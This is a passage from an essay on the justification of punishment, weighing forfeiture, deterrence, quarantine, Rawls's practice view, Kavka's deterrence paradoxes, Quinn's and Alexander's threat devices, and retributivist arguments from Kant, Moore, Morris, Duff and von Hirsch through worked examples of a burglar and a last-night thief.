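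The exchange of duties is also open to question, since Frank never agreed to protect Omar. Tadros says that if this part of the argument fails, punishment could still be justified where it protects the offender's own victim, or where the offence endangered other people by making the criminal law less effective.

### Distributing unavoidable harm

Other philosophers, including Daniel Farrell and Phillip Montague, compare punishment more directly to self-defence. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Montague's argument, an attacker culpably creates a situation in which either he or his victim will be hurt, and it is fair to make sure that he is the one. A state may do this to stop a crime in progress, and it may also threaten future offenders to protect possible victims. The threat will work only if the state carries it out, so the state may punish the people it has failed to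 deter.

Tadros uses a related principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. According to Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books' *The Ends of Harm*, the principle is that if someone's wrongful choice means that either he or another person must suffer, he should suffer, unless the harm to the other person would be much smaller.

Critics object that the analogy with self-defence permits too much. Many philosophers think that people may defend themselves even against an innocent threat, such as someone blown towards them by the wind, so the analogy might allow a state to punish innocent people to keep its threats credible. Montague can answer that his argument applies only to people who culpably create the danger. Critics also object that people may use far more force to stop an attack than a court should inflict afterwards. He can answer this too, if the harm left to prevent after a crime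 is usually smaller or less certain than the harm of an attack in progress.

The most important objection in Frank's case is that he is not the person who threatens next year's victims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares general deterrence to frightening off an attacker by grabbing and hurting a bystander who once attacked you. The danger Frank created for Ruth is over, and the new danger comes from would-be burglars.

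Part of the new danger does come from Frank, however. Without his crime there would have been 100 other burglaries, and if he goes free there will be 103. Because of his burglary, either he or three more households must suffer, and it seems fair to choose him. But imprisoning him would also prevent seven burglaries that would have happened even if he had never gone near Ruth's house. He did not create that danger, so the fairness of making him bear the harm he caused cannot justify imprisoning him to reduce it.

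The argument may therefore support a sentence shorter than a year. If a month in prison would bring the number of burglaries back down to 100, it would remove the extra danger that Frank created. Even a month might be too much if it were far worse for him than three burglaries would be for the victims. One could reply that burglars collectively make burglary common, so each should bear a share of the burden of controlling it. But Frank, like Ruth, did not choose what other burglars do. Making him responsible for the remaining seven burglaries would require Tadros's view that he owes other people protection because of what he did to Ruth.

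Warren Quinn first defended a right to threaten punishment, then derived the right to punish from it.

### Quarantine

Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso are sceptical about free will, so they deny that offenders are to blame in the way that desert requires. They would replace punishment with a system modelled on public health. On their view, a state may confine a dangerous offender to protect others, just as it may quarantine someone who has a dangerous infection even though he is not to blame for it.

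The quarantine model avoids the objection to punishing offenders in order to deter others, because the authorities do not use the person they confine. They would be just as well off if he did not exist, whereas a court that wants to make an example of an offender needs him. If confining him also deters other people, that is a welcome side effect, but not the justification for confining him.

Frank must therefore go free. He is no danger to anyone, and a state may not punish him to deter others, just as it may not quarantine a healthy man to persuade others to wash their hands. The town will have 103 burglaries instead of 93, and might eventually have more, because people who planned to commit only one burglary could expect to go free if they could prove they would never commit another.

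The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that, without responsibility and desert, the quarantine model cannot in principle rule out disproportionate treatment. A compulsive shoplifter might remain dangerous to shops for forty years. The model also makes it unclear why the state should wait for a crime if a reliable test could identify dangerous people. Defenders can reply that public health has its own standard of proportion, under which confinement should be no more restrictive than the danger requires. Nobody would quarantine a person for decades because he had a cold. This standard protects the shoplifter, but gives less protection to a man who has not yet done anything wrong and will probably kill someone.

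This view also faces a practical difficulty. If offenders are no more to blame than patients, the state should make their confinement as comfortable as it can. But greater comfort will make confinement less of a deterrent to others, so the state may have to confine more people. Defenders could answer that losing one's liberty is unpleasant even in comfortable surroundings, and that the state should put more effort into preventing crime by other means. How serious the problem is depends on how much of prison's deterrent effect comes from its harshness.

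Since quarantine is not punishment, the model may offer a good response to dangerous people, but it cannot show that punishing them is justified.

### Removing a barrier or supplying a reason

On the constrained purposive view, only good ends give reasons to punish. The means principle forbids harming people as a means of benefiting others. An account of why this principle does not apply to offenders could undermine the constrained purposive view if it also made wrongdoing a reason to punish.

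On the forfeiture view, Frank's crime makes it permissible to imprison him, but the reason to do so is to prevent the ten burglaries. The weak version would not allow imprisoning him if it would deter nobody. On the strong version, a private person who imprisoned him for no good purpose would violate no right, but Frank's lack of a right would not give that person a reason to imprison him. Wellman agrees that such a punisher could be morally despicable, and he thinks that state punishment must serve important functions.

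Wrongdoing plays a slightly larger role when punishment is justified as a way to distribute unavoidable harm. Frank's crime is a reason for the harm to fall on him rather than on three other households. But if the town could prevent the extra burglaries without hurting anybody, his crime would give it no reason to hurt him. In the quarantine model, a crime serves only as evidence of danger, so the barrier can be removed without one.

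The duty view is harder to classify. Suppose the town could prevent the same ten burglaries either by imprisoning Frank or by imposing a tax that caused the same total hardship, spread among people who had done nothing wrong. If only good ends count in favour of punishment, the two options seem equally good. On Tadros's view, there is a further reason to imprison Frank, because he owes this protection and the taxpayers may not. Similarly, a debt permits a creditor to take the money and is also a reason why the debtor, rather than somebody else, should pay.

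So the duty view does make wrongdoing part of the reason to punish, but it isn't a form of positive retributivism, because that reason disappears when the punishment would protect nobody. Tadros says that a state should abandon punishment if it does not reduce crime. A retributivist might answer that "what an offender owes" just means what he deserves. Tadros replies that people do not acquire duties because they deserve to have them, and that a retributivist who means only this by desert has accepted the duty view under a confusing name. The substantive disagreement is over whether there would be any reason to punish Frank if it helped no one. Tadros and the constrained purposive view agree that there would not.

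The constrained view can therefore be reconciled with the means principle, but its defenders must give something up. If they rely on forfeiture, they can keep the view unchanged, but they lack a good explanation of why Frank's loss of rights permits the court to harm him for the benefit of strangers. They can instead rely on the distribution of harm, which is better motivated but probably supports only milder sentences. Or they can adopt the duty view, which gives the fullest explanation of why the court may use Frank, but then they must accept that good ends, though necessary for every reason to punish, are not always the whole reason.

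## Rules, threats and the moment of punishing

A state threatens thieves with prison to deter theft. By the time a court sentences a thief, the threat has failed to deter him, and the court cannot undo the theft. If only good ends give reasons to punish, the court has a reason to carry out the threat only if doing so will achieve some good.

The usual answer is that punishing an offender keeps the next threat believable. In the town with the street lighting, an offence does 10 units of harm and the mild sanction does 8 units to the offender. If publicly excusing one offender would lead to even one more offence, the town should punish him. Prison may also reform or contain an offender, but those purposes are separate from the threat.

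This answer works only if there are more offences to prevent and people hear what the court did. Suppose a mine is closing, and everyone in the surrounding settlement will leave for good on Friday and scatter. To discourage looting in the final weeks, the local court announces that any thief will spend six months in a mainland prison. On Thursday night Nora steals a neighbour's generator, which the police return undamaged the next morning. Nora will never steal again, and nobody will ever learn whether she went to prison, so imprisoning her would protect no one. A court in a large country faces the same question of whether to carry out the punishment whenever it could announce a sentence and secretly release the offender.

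If the court should let Nora go, the residents may foresee that it will. If they know that the court punishes only for the sake of the future, they know that it will not punish a theft on the last night, so Thursday's threat deters nobody. Punishing a theft on Wednesday then can't make Thursday's threat believable, so the court has no reason to punish that theft either. The same reasoning applies to Tuesday, and eventually to the whole month. Real legal systems avoid this collapse because they have no known last day, but they handle some cases that hardly anyone hears about.

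### The legislator and the judge

Rawls (1955) offers a solution in *Two Concepts of Rules*. He imagines a son asking his father why a certain man is in jail. The father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father says it is to protect good people from bad people. Legislators answer the general question by looking forward to the effects of having a system of punishment, while judges answer the question about the particular man by looking back at what he did. On this view, Nora's judge does not need a purpose for her six months, because the lawmakers had one when they made the rule and the judge's job is to apply that rule.

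The judge punishes Nora because the law requires it, and the law is justified by its good effects. Punishing her for that reason does not make the judge a positive retributivist.

Rawls used the distinction to defend utilitarianism against an example much like the sheriff case, in which officials hang an innocent man to stop a run of cruel crimes. He objected that the example leaves out who has the power to decide this and under what rules. He described the institution it would require, which he called "telishment". Under this institution, senior judges may arrange for a court to convict an innocent man, but only during a wave of similar offences and when they think this would be best for society. They must first consult the police chief, the justice minister and some legislators.

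Rawls thought telishment would fail on utilitarian grounds. It depends on systematic deception, so it would be hard to check what officials were doing. Citizens would not know whether a convicted man was guilty, whether to feel sorry for him, or whether the same thing might happen to them. Rawls compared punishment to a price system, which influences people because they know the price of an act in advance. Telishment is more like a shop that changes its prices at random and reveals them only after the customer has agreed to buy.

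This is a better argument than the warning that a particular secret might come out. Even if the officials never let a secret slip, the public would know that officials had the power to convict innocent people, and that would ruin trust in verdicts. But the argument is a prediction, and Rawls says only that a utilitarian justification of telishment is "most unlikely". The argument also applies only to institutions. A sheriff who frames one man without authority to do so creates no institution, and he frightens nobody as long as he keeps quiet. Rawls can say that the sheriff has gone beyond his office, but a utilitarian still has to explain why that matters if the results are good.

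### When the judge can see that the rule fails

Nora's judge faces the same difficulty. The rule exists to prevent theft, but the judge can see that applying it to Nora will not prevent any. A judge who reasons only from purposes seems to have no reason to apply it.

Rawls answers that a judge is not entitled to raise this question. Someone might give utilitarian reasons for keeping or changing the rules of chess, but a player cannot use such reasons to justify a move. He makes the same point about a son who has promised his dying father, with nobody else present, to deal with the estate in a certain way. Breaking the promise would not weaken the practice of promising, because no one would know, yet the son seems just as bound by his promise. Rawls explains that the point of promising is to give up one's freedom to decide later what would be best, so someone who defends breaking a promise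 only by saying that it was best on the whole does not understand what promising is.

These analogies show what the judge may do as a judge, but not what she has most reason to do overall. A chess player may not move a bishop like a knight, but she can stop playing. Similarly, the judge could deliberately lose Nora's file. She might refuse to do so because she swore to apply the law, or because it would be unfair to earlier thieves who served their six months. These are good reasons, but neither is about any benefit of sending Nora to prison. The example of the promise to the father has the same weakness, since many people would say that the son owes it to his father to keep his word, regardless of how useful promising is to society.

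The purposive reasoner can say that judges who look for useless punishments will consider too many punishments useless. This is Hare's argument about officials who frame people, and it gives judges good reason to follow the rule whenever they are unsure. But Nora's judge is sure that punishing her would do no good. The legislature could instead write an exception for useless punishments into the law, but the residents would read it and know that thefts on the last night would go unpunished. The legislature wants a judge who will send Nora to prison even though it does no good, and it wants everyone to know this about the judge. So there is a purposive case for appointing such a judge, but it does not follow that she has a purposive reason to do what the legislature appointed her to do.

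### Intending to do what one should not do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) examines an extreme version of this gap, in which a nation can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would plainly be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. But the intention would very likely prevent the attack, in which case nobody would die.

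A common principle is that if it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is also wrong to intend to do it if they arise. *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989) calls this the wrongful intentions principle. Kavka rejects it for cases like nuclear deterrence, where so much depends on having the intention, and concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Opponents of nuclear weapons also disagree about the principle. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan says there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence, but he does not think the argument from this principle is one of them.

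Kavka then points out that a rational and good leader could not form the intention to retaliate. She knows she would have decisive reasons not to do it, and she can't intend to do something she knows she will not do. To protect her country, she would have to make herself less rational or less good, and Kavka thinks it could be right for her to try.

Nora's case is less disturbing, because she is guilty and six months in prison is far less serious than a massacre. If her guilt removes the moral barrier to punishing her, her sentence is pointless rather than monstrous. But the court still faces Kavka's problem about rationality, because it cannot sincerely intend on Wednesday to do what it knows it will have no reason to do on Friday.

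The philosopher MacIntosh suggests that a rational agent in this position should first change her desires so that carrying out the threat would satisfy them. A judge who wanted thieves to suffer for its own sake would have no trouble sentencing Nora, and thieves who knew this would fear the judge. Officials who reason purposively might therefore have reason to become positive retributivists. This would not show that retributivism is true, because a useful belief can be false. But it does suggest that a society of consistent purposive reasoners might be worse at deterring crime than one that believes in desert.

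### Plans and their parts

The philosopher David Gauthier originally denied that Kavka's leader is trapped. He argued in 1984 that people should assess whole plans rather than single acts. If the best plan is to threaten retaliation, and the threat works only if one will retaliate, then retaliating is rational when the time comes, even though nobody would choose it on its own. On this view, the court was right to adopt its plan for the mining settlement and is therefore right to imprison Nora.

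Gauthier's argument has some appeal because people who reliably carry out their threats do better than people who don't, since fewer people attack them. But David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, denied that an act is rational just because the intention to do it was. Being someone who retaliates may be useful, just as a reputation for a violent temper may be, but it does not follow that each violent act is sensible. Also, the plan's benefits come from deterring people, and the court keeps those benefits whether or not Nora goes to prison.

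In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) revised his theory to say that carrying out a plan is rational only if one can expect to do better by carrying it out than if one had never adopted it. By this test, keeping an assurance can be rational even though carrying out a failed threat is not. Suppose two farmers agree that one will help with the other's harvest this week and receive help next week. Each gains 10 units from being helped and loses 4 by helping. The farmer who gets help first and then keeps his word ends up 6 units better off than if he had made no agreement. Suppose instead that a shopkeeper threatens to take a thief to court at great expense, and the thief steals anyway. She loses 10 units from the theft and would lose another 8 from the lawsuit, so carrying out the threat would leave her 18 units worse off. If she had never made the threat, she would have lost only 10.

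Nora's court might pass the revised test if it counts its whole policy. Suppose the announcement prevented five other thefts, a gain of 50 units, and imprisoning Nora is a loss of 8. The court has still done better than if it had threatened nobody. The result therefore depends on whether the plan is to deter Nora or to deter everyone, and applying Gauthier's test requires some way to decide which plan to assess. Even on the broader reading, the objection about the plan's benefits remains, because the five thefts would stay prevented if the court released Nora now.

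### Devices that punish

Warren Quinn's *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985) takes it for granted that punishment is useful and asks what gives a community the right to impose it on an adult. Quinn derives the right to punish from the right to threaten punishment, reversing the natural view that states may threaten punishment because they may punish.

His argument, which Farrell (1990) criticises in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, relies on an imaginary device that detects a wrong and then harms the wrongdoer. Once activated, no one can switch it off for a set period. The owner tells everyone about it.

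1. People may protect themselves by activating such a device, within limits on how much harm it does.
2. A serious threat to punish wrongdoers protects people in the same way, with officials doing what the device would do, so people may make such threats too.
3. If a threat violates nobody's rights, carrying it out as announced does not violate anybody's rights either.
4. So punishing an offender as threatened does not violate his rights.

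The first step is plausible because activating the device hurts no one, and if it deters everyone, nobody will be hurt later either. It makes innocent people less likely to suffer, and potential attackers will suffer only if they knowingly attack. Since they have no right to attack, the device does not take away any freedom they were entitled to.

Quinn's argument is also a response to the means principle. A device outside Ruth's house would threaten Frank to keep him out. If he broke in anyway, he would suffer the harm meant to deter him, and nobody would need to use him as an example to others. In *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, Otsuka (1996) reports that Quinn thought it wrong to punish someone solely to deter other people. Otsuka disagrees and argues that the right of self-protection can itself support such punishment.

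### One act or two

Farrell accepts that one may activate the device but denies that this justifies carrying out every threat one was entitled to make. The device's owner acts only once, while the crime can still be prevented. Someone who threatens and then punishes acts twice, and the punishment comes after the crime.

Farrell imagines being alone on a desert island with one other man, who is likely to try to kill him. He thinks he could justifiably activate a device that would kill the man if he attacked. Now suppose Farrell has no device and threatens to kill the man if he attacks. The man attacks, fails, and has a complete change of heart, and Farrell has conclusive evidence that he will never attack anyone again. Killing him now would protect nobody. The device would have killed him in the same circumstances, but the reason for activating it was to prevent the attack, and that reason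 no longer applies.

Alexander (1980) illustrates the difference in *The Doomsday Machine* with a castle owner who comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser in his moat. The trespasser knew about the crocodiles, but the owner can call them off with a whistle. Most people would think he must call them off. If they are right, control at the moment of harm matters morally, and Quinn cannot simply replace the device with an official.

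A defender of Quinn could reply that this makes the trespasser's life depend, absurdly, on whether the owner kept the whistle. The owner must blow it if he has it, but he was apparently free to throw it away the day before, when doing so would have made his moat more frightening. The objection is fair, but it may count against Quinn's first step instead. Perhaps the owner should not have given up the power to save a repentant trespasser, and people should hesitate before creating anything with a fixed disposition to sanction, whether a moat or an AI system.

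Even if every step is correct, Quinn's argument from devices shows only that punishing Nora would not violate her rights. Like forfeiture, it removes an objection to punishing her but gives the judge no reason to do it, so it does not solve the timing problem.

Farrell does think threats matter. Suppose the attacker on the island remains dangerous. Farrell thinks that, even without a warning, fairness would allow imprisoning him for perhaps six months to undo the extra danger his attack created. But he had been threatened with two years, and it would take about that long to deter a second attack. Farrell thinks the person who made the threat may now impose the full two years. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, similarly describes cases in which inflicting a harm would ordinarily be wrong but may become permissible once someone has ignored a threat of it.

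The attacker could object that Farrell put his own credibility at stake by making the threat, so he cannot blame anyone else for having to protect it. Farrell answers that if people could make threats but never carry them out, others would soon stop believing them. If innocent people may defend themselves with threats, and threats work only if they are enforced, then innocent people may enforce them.

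This improves on the idea that an offender must bear only the harm he caused. If Frank had gone free, his burglary would have led to three more, which seemed to justify a sentence of perhaps a month. If the town had announced a year in prison for burglary, and had to impose it to be believed, Farrell's argument might justify the whole year. But it would not justify imprisoning Nora, because the court has no credibility left to protect. Farrell's view therefore also leaves the residents unprotected on the last night if they can work out what the court will do.

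### Death for overparking

If a fair warning allows people to inflict harm that would otherwise be wrong, it isn't obvious that anything limits how much harm they may threaten. Alexander takes this possibility seriously and imagines a Doomsday Machine, a satellite that detects every crime and the offender's state of mind. It instantly disintegrates anyone who knowingly commits a crime without an excuse, even overparking. Everyone knows about it, and nobody can stop it from firing.

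Alexander compares the machine, outrageous as it seems, with ordinary precautions. Suppose a burglar telephones a householder to say that he is going to search the house for valuables, and asks him to leave them in plain sight because he has a weak heart. The householder hides them on a high shelf, and the burglar dies looking for them. Or suppose someone who cannot swim announces that he will try to cross a castle's moat. Neither owner has to make the crime safer. Alexander thinks the same reasoning applies to the machine, since it too endangers only people who know the risk and have no right to do what they are doing.

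Alexander therefore proposes two principles for crime prevention. The act that triggers the harm must be wrong, and the offender must have adequate notice. If both conditions hold, the harm may exceed what the offender deserves and even what is needed to prevent the offence. He describes a sheriff who faces 500 people sunbathing illegally on the courthouse lawn. Instead of paying deputies to carry them off, the sheriff may set up an automatic machine gun, warn the sunbathers that it will start firing in five minutes, and leave.

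Alexander supports this by comparing crime to gambling. Adults may gamble away things they deserve to keep, so a criminal who knows the odds and loses has no complaint. But understanding a bet doesn't always make it binding. If two people bet their freedom on a game of cards, the winner may not enslave the loser. The criminal also doesn't choose the stakes, and severe penalties will mostly hurt people who are bad at judging risks.

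The comparison with hiding valuables is also weak. The householder wants to keep his property and would be just as happy if the burglar gave up unharmed. His precaution doesn't rely on harm, whereas the machine works by threatening people with death. The moat is closer to the machine, since it protects the castle partly by being dangerous. But draining the moat would leave the castle open, whereas the satellite's operators could reprogram it to impose fines. Even Alexander is unsure whether there are limits to the penalties people may threaten. He also leaves open whether humans may carry out such a penalty themselves, because for them it is a choice rather than a risk that the offender took.

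The philosopher Alan Goldman objected that warning people of an injustice does not make it just, and that a society may not cut off thieves' hands merely because it said it would. Alexander answers that Goldman asserts this without proving it. But the example of the shopkeeper and the chocolate bar supports Goldman. If it is wrong for the shopkeeper to shoot a thief to save a chocolate bar, a sign in the window warning that he shoots thieves does not make it right, even though the sign satisfies both of Alexander's principles. Farrell therefore limits threats to the harm that someone may inflict in direct self-defence against the same offence.

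A purposive reasoner can object separately that the machine fails the net benefit test, even though the driver had fair warning. Suppose that fines reduce deliberate overparking in a city from 1,000 cases a year to 100, and the machine reduces it to one. Compared with the fines, the machine prevents 99 more parking offences and kills one person. If the machine were certain to deter everyone, it would never kill anybody, and someone who relies only on consequences would have to accept it if the fear it caused were small enough. A defender of the constrained view could still object to threatening everyone with death for parking too long.

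## Desert and censure as reasons to punish

Nora's judge could find no purpose in sending her to prison for stealing the generator, because everyone was leaving, she would never steal again, and nobody would hear about her sentence. A positive retributivist would say that Nora deserves some punishment for the theft, and that this is a reason to punish her even if it does nobody any good.

### The last murderer

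Kant made the same claim about a worse crime in 1797. He imagined the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter throughout the world. He wrote that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, because otherwise the murderer will not have received what his deeds deserve and the people will share the blame for that injustice. He also thought that if doctors proposed to spare a condemned man who agreed to dangerous experiments and survived them, the court should refuse, however much medicine might gain.

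Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* explains this strictness by Kant's principle of equality, which requires equal punishments for equally bad crimes. A student who has spent weeks on an essay may object if a classmate gets the same grade for one he threw together in an hour, even if her own grade is right. But equality cannot be the whole explanation, because the islanders would also have treated murderers equally if they had never executed any. They first need to know what murderers deserve. Kant's answer was that a punishment should resemble the crime, though not always literally. A nobleman who insults a poorer man should have to apologise in public and kiss the man's hand, since he might hardly notice a fine. Kant thought death was the only adequate punishment for murder.

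This shows a court how to match punishments to crimes, but it does not explain why wrongdoers should suffer at all. In *Moore's Moral Facts and the Gap in the Retributive Theory*, Rosebury (2011) quotes Kant's admission that reason can neither discern nor prove a necessary link between moral badness and suffering. Kant took the link to be part of the concept of punishment.

### Moore's argument from particular cases

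The American legal philosopher Michael Moore tries to supply the missing argument. His encyclopedia article *Retributivism* defends the view that courts should punish people when, and only when, they deserve it. To avoid circularity, he uses "deserves punishment" to mean that a person is morally to blame, not that someone ought to punish them. In his view, that blame gives the state a duty to punish, not just permission, even if every victim would prefer mercy.

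Moore admits that he cannot defend retribution by pointing to its good effects, because someone who punishes the guilty to comfort victims or prevent lynchings is pursuing those purposes, not retribution. But a utilitarian cannot say what happiness is good for either, so every moral theory has to treat something as good in itself. Moore therefore borrows Rawls's method, used for the distribution of wealth, of supporting a general principle by showing that it fits people's considered judgments about particular cases.

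One of his cases comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An eight-year-old boy accidentally hurts a nobleman's dog, and the next morning the nobleman has his hounds tear the boy apart in front of his mother. Ivan Karamazov asks his gentle brother Alyosha whether they should shoot the man, and Alyosha says yes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes a less inflammatory case. An illness has left a convicted rapist unable to rape again, and he has enough money that he has no need to commit other crimes. The judge could send him to a tropical island he has always wanted to visit, on condition that he regularly lets officials film him in prison clothes, so that the public believes he is serving a hard sentence. This is the convincing pretence that Bentham's reasoning seemed to recommend, and it would deter as well as real imprisonment. Many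 people still feel there is some reason to punish the man more harshly.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) sets out Moore's argument in two premises and a conclusion. With the judgments themselves added as a separate step, it runs:

1. People are justified in accepting whatever moral principle best accounts for their judgments about particular cases.
2. They judge that a state should punish certain wrongdoers even when this would do no other good.
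3. The principle that the guilty deserve punishment, and that giving it to them is good in itself, best accounts for those judgments.
4. So people are justified in accepting that principle.

Dolinko attacked the first premise by imagining two men in about 1800 who agree, case after case, that they should discriminate against women. The principle that women are inferior fits their judgments well, but that is hardly a reason to believe it. Moore (1993), in *Justifying Retributivism*, replies that eyesight also sometimes misleads people, yet what they see is still evidence. This reply shows that the method can produce evidence, but a person can check a doubtful sighting by walking closer, and it is less clear how to check a doubtful feeling about desert.

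The criminologist Nigel Walker questioned the second premise, because not everyone reacts to such cases as Moore does. He expected Moore to blame this on a poor upbringing, and said that the reaction would then be learned rather than an inborn intuition. Moore answers that a physicist also needs an education to recognise the track of a proton, but the proton still helps to cause what she sees. In the same way, he thinks, people may need a moral education to notice desert that is really there.

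The third premise seems the weakest, because other principles may account for the same judgments. The judge in the tropical island case must choose between sending the rapist to prison and giving him his ideal holiday, and one can object to rewarding a rapist without thinking he ought to suffer. Rosebury shares Alyosha's reaction to the nobleman, but notices that his own anger is partly a wish for the man to be gone from the world, not for him to feel pain. He also points out that the story puts readers at the scene of the killing, where the law is powerless. A prisoner in court is at everyone's mercy, and people who would have shot the nobleman on the spot may hesitate about what to do with him a year later.

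Engen (2015), in *The Reactive Sentiments and the Justification of Punishment*, offers an example that avoids this last difficulty. The police catch the assassin of a civil rights leader many years after the murder. Society has changed so much that such a killing could no longer achieve anything, so punishing him would not reduce crime. There still seems to be a reason to punish him, even though the heat of the moment has long passed. Engen thinks the reason is to express the community's indignation, and he does not infer that the assassin deserves to suffer.

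### The guilt one would feel oneself

Friedrich Nietzsche suspected that the desire to punish comes from fear, envy, cruelty and resentment, which would make it a poor guide to what is right. Moore's most original reply is to ask people to imagine that they committed the crime themselves. A decent person who had killed a child would feel terrible guilt, and would probably think that he ought to suffer for it. That judgment could not come from envy or a cowardly wish to hurt someone weaker, because he is judging himself. Moore regards guilt as a virtuous emotion and so as better evidence than anger. He adds that holding only oneself to this standard would be condescending, because it would treat other people as less than fully responsible adults.

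This removes much of the suspicion that retributivists are merely vindictive, but guilt does not clearly support hard treatment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal punishment observes, people can agree that anger is an appropriate response to a wrong and still resist the desire to hit back. They could likewise accept guilt as appropriate and resist the desire for suffering that often comes with it. A driver who has killed a child through carelessness may want a court to punish him, but he may equally want to confess, beg the parents' forgiveness, or spend his life making roads safer. It is not obvious that only the first wish shows what he deserves.

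Guilt is also painful in itself, which suggests a more modest idea of desert. Perhaps wrongdoers deserve only to feel guilty, because someone who has done a terrible thing ought to understand what they did, and nobody can do that without pain. On this view, the killer who is already crushed by remorse has what he deserves. The nobleman, who feels nothing, does not, but locking him up would make him feel guilty only if it changed how he sees what he did.

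### Fair play

Moore dismisses most attempts to derive desert from some deeper principle. He thinks that metaphors such as paying a debt to society or restoring the moral order, once explained, mean only that wrongdoers deserve punishment. He makes a possible exception for an argument that the American philosopher Herbert Morris gave in *Persons and Punishment* (1968).

Morris started from the benefits everyone gets from the criminal law. Nora could sleep safely in the settlement because her neighbours left her belongings alone, and they could sleep safely only if she left theirs alone. Each of them carried a burden of self-restraint for the others' sake. When Nora took the generator, she kept the benefit of their restraint but stopped carrying her share of the burden. That was unfair to all of them, and returning the generator does not make it fair. The court removes her unfair advantage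 by imposing a new burden on her.

This explains why an offender owes something to people other than the victim, and why the state enforces that obligation, since it maintains the law that benefits everyone. It also gives a reason for punishing Nora on the last night. Her neighbours restrained themselves all month, and their leaving does not undo the unfairness to them.

This account makes it hard to rank crimes plausibly. If the offender's advantage is freedom from the burden of self-restraint, a heavier burden should mean a greater advantage. Most people find it easy not to murder anyone and quite hard to pay all their taxes, so tax evasion would give the greater advantage and deserve the harsher sentence. If the advantage is instead the freedom to ignore the law in general, every offender gains the same advantage, and a murderer deserves no more punishment than a shoplifter.

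The American philosopher Michael Davis proposed measuring the advantage an offender takes by imagining that the government auctions a limited number of licences to commit each crime. The higher the price of a licence, the greater the advantage taken by someone who commits the crime without one. A rich man might pay far more to evade his taxes than anyone would pay to beat up a stranger, which would rank tax evasion as the worse crime. Davis could answer that society can tolerate few licensed beatings, so those licences would be scarce and expensive. That may correct the ranking, but only because the number of licences depends on how harmful the crime is, so it would be simpler to rank crimes by harm and blame directly.

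The fair-play account also seems to misdescribe serious crimes. Rape is wrong because of what the rapist does to his victim, and it would be strange to tell her that the court is punishing him for taking advantage of everybody who refrained from rape. Fair play better explains why it is wrong to evade taxes or fish out of season, since the offender relies on other people's obedience and often harms nobody in particular.

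### Deserved censure

The idea that wrongdoers deserve condemnation is less mysterious than the idea that they deserve to suffer. Whether or not burglars deserve to suffer, it seems plain that people may condemn them for burglary, and that a community may do so publicly if burglary is its business. Feinberg drew attention to punishment's role in expressing condemnation when he criticised the classical definition of punishment. Later philosophers used this role to justify punishment, arguing that a state should punish wrongdoers because they deserve its censure.

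The retributive view of censure holds that a drunk driver deserves it even if he and everyone else ignore it. Staying silent would treat his conduct as acceptable and the pedestrian he injured as someone who did not matter. If a government instead denounced drunk driving to make people drive sober, that would be an ordinary purposive reason.

Feinberg himself raised this difficulty by imagining a solemn public ritual, with music, drama and the mystery of religion, that would condemn a crime so emphatically that nobody could doubt the community meant it. Hard treatment would then add nothing to the message. A court that convicts Nora already condemns her, and it could do so at length in front of her neighbours, so sending her to prison for six months needs a further justification. Moore gives the same problem as a reason not to count expressive theories as retributivist, because they make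 punishment a means of sending a message that a shaming ceremony could send as well.

### Why censure might need hard treatment

Perhaps words alone would not convince anybody. If a judge called a rape an appalling crime and then sent the rapist home, his victim could reasonably conclude that the court did not think it very serious. But what a sentence expresses depends largely on what people are used to. Two years look like an insult to the victim in a country where rapists usually serve ten, but express grave condemnation where the worst offenders serve three. So this reply supports some visible burden, probably a much lighter one than many countries now impose. It also makes the case for hard treatment depend on how well it communicates a message, a kind of reason retributivists usually reject. And prison may distract offenders from the message, because an inmate may spend his days thinking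 about food, boredom and other inmates, and hardly think about his victim.

Engen argues that the connection lies in the nature of blame. Following the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, he holds that to blame people is to feel resentment or indignation towards them, and that sanctions are a natural way to express these feelings. He denies that indignation includes a belief that the wrongdoer ought to suffer, and uses this to explain cases that are difficult for retributivists. An offender may enjoy his community service, and prison may take someone out of a dangerous life and give him meals and medical care. If the purpose were deserved suffering, both punishments would have failed, but neither seems to have. A retributivist can reply that offenders deserve to lose something valuable, such as their freedom, whether or not they end up worse off. Engen's view also has the same weakness as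 the argument from guilt, because even if sanctions are a natural way to express indignation, there are others, such as shouting, and a community can choose which to use.

The British philosopher Antony Duff treats hard treatment as part of how punishment communicates censure. He compares punishment to a penance, the task that a priest sets someone who has confessed a sin. An offender who understands the censure addressed to him will repent and want to change and make amends. People are good at avoiding uncomfortable thoughts, so a burden that lasts for months helps to keep the offender's mind on what he did. It also lets him make a weightier apology than saying sorry. Frank might spend his weekends repairing the doors and windows of burgled houses, which would make him face the effects of burglary and show Ruth that he takes her seriously.

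Duff's account fits sentences like Frank's much better than it fits a year in a crowded cell, so it would condemn much of what courts now do. It also faces objections of principle, since an apology that a court extracts by force seems worthless, and a liberal state arguably has no business working on its citizens' consciences. Duff can answer that the court requires the offender only to go through the penance and leaves him free to remain unmoved. But many offenders will remain unmoved, and for them the sentence is simply a burden. If the court knows that a burglar will never repent, Duff has to say that the burglar should still have the chance, which is a stronger reason to offer a penance than to compel one.

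The criminologist Andrew von Hirsch avoids this intrusion into the offender's soul. In *Censure and Sanctions* (1993), he argues that censure gives people a moral reason not to offend, and that hard treatment adds a prudential, or self-interested, one. Both have a role because most people want to do right but are open to temptation. They can respond to moral censure, but someone tempted to steal may be glad of an extra reason not to. Von Hirsch insists that the prudential reason must only supplement the moral one. Penalties should therefore be moderate, so that the threat does not drown out the moral appeal, and each should reflect how blameworthy the offence was rather than how much deterrence the state wants.

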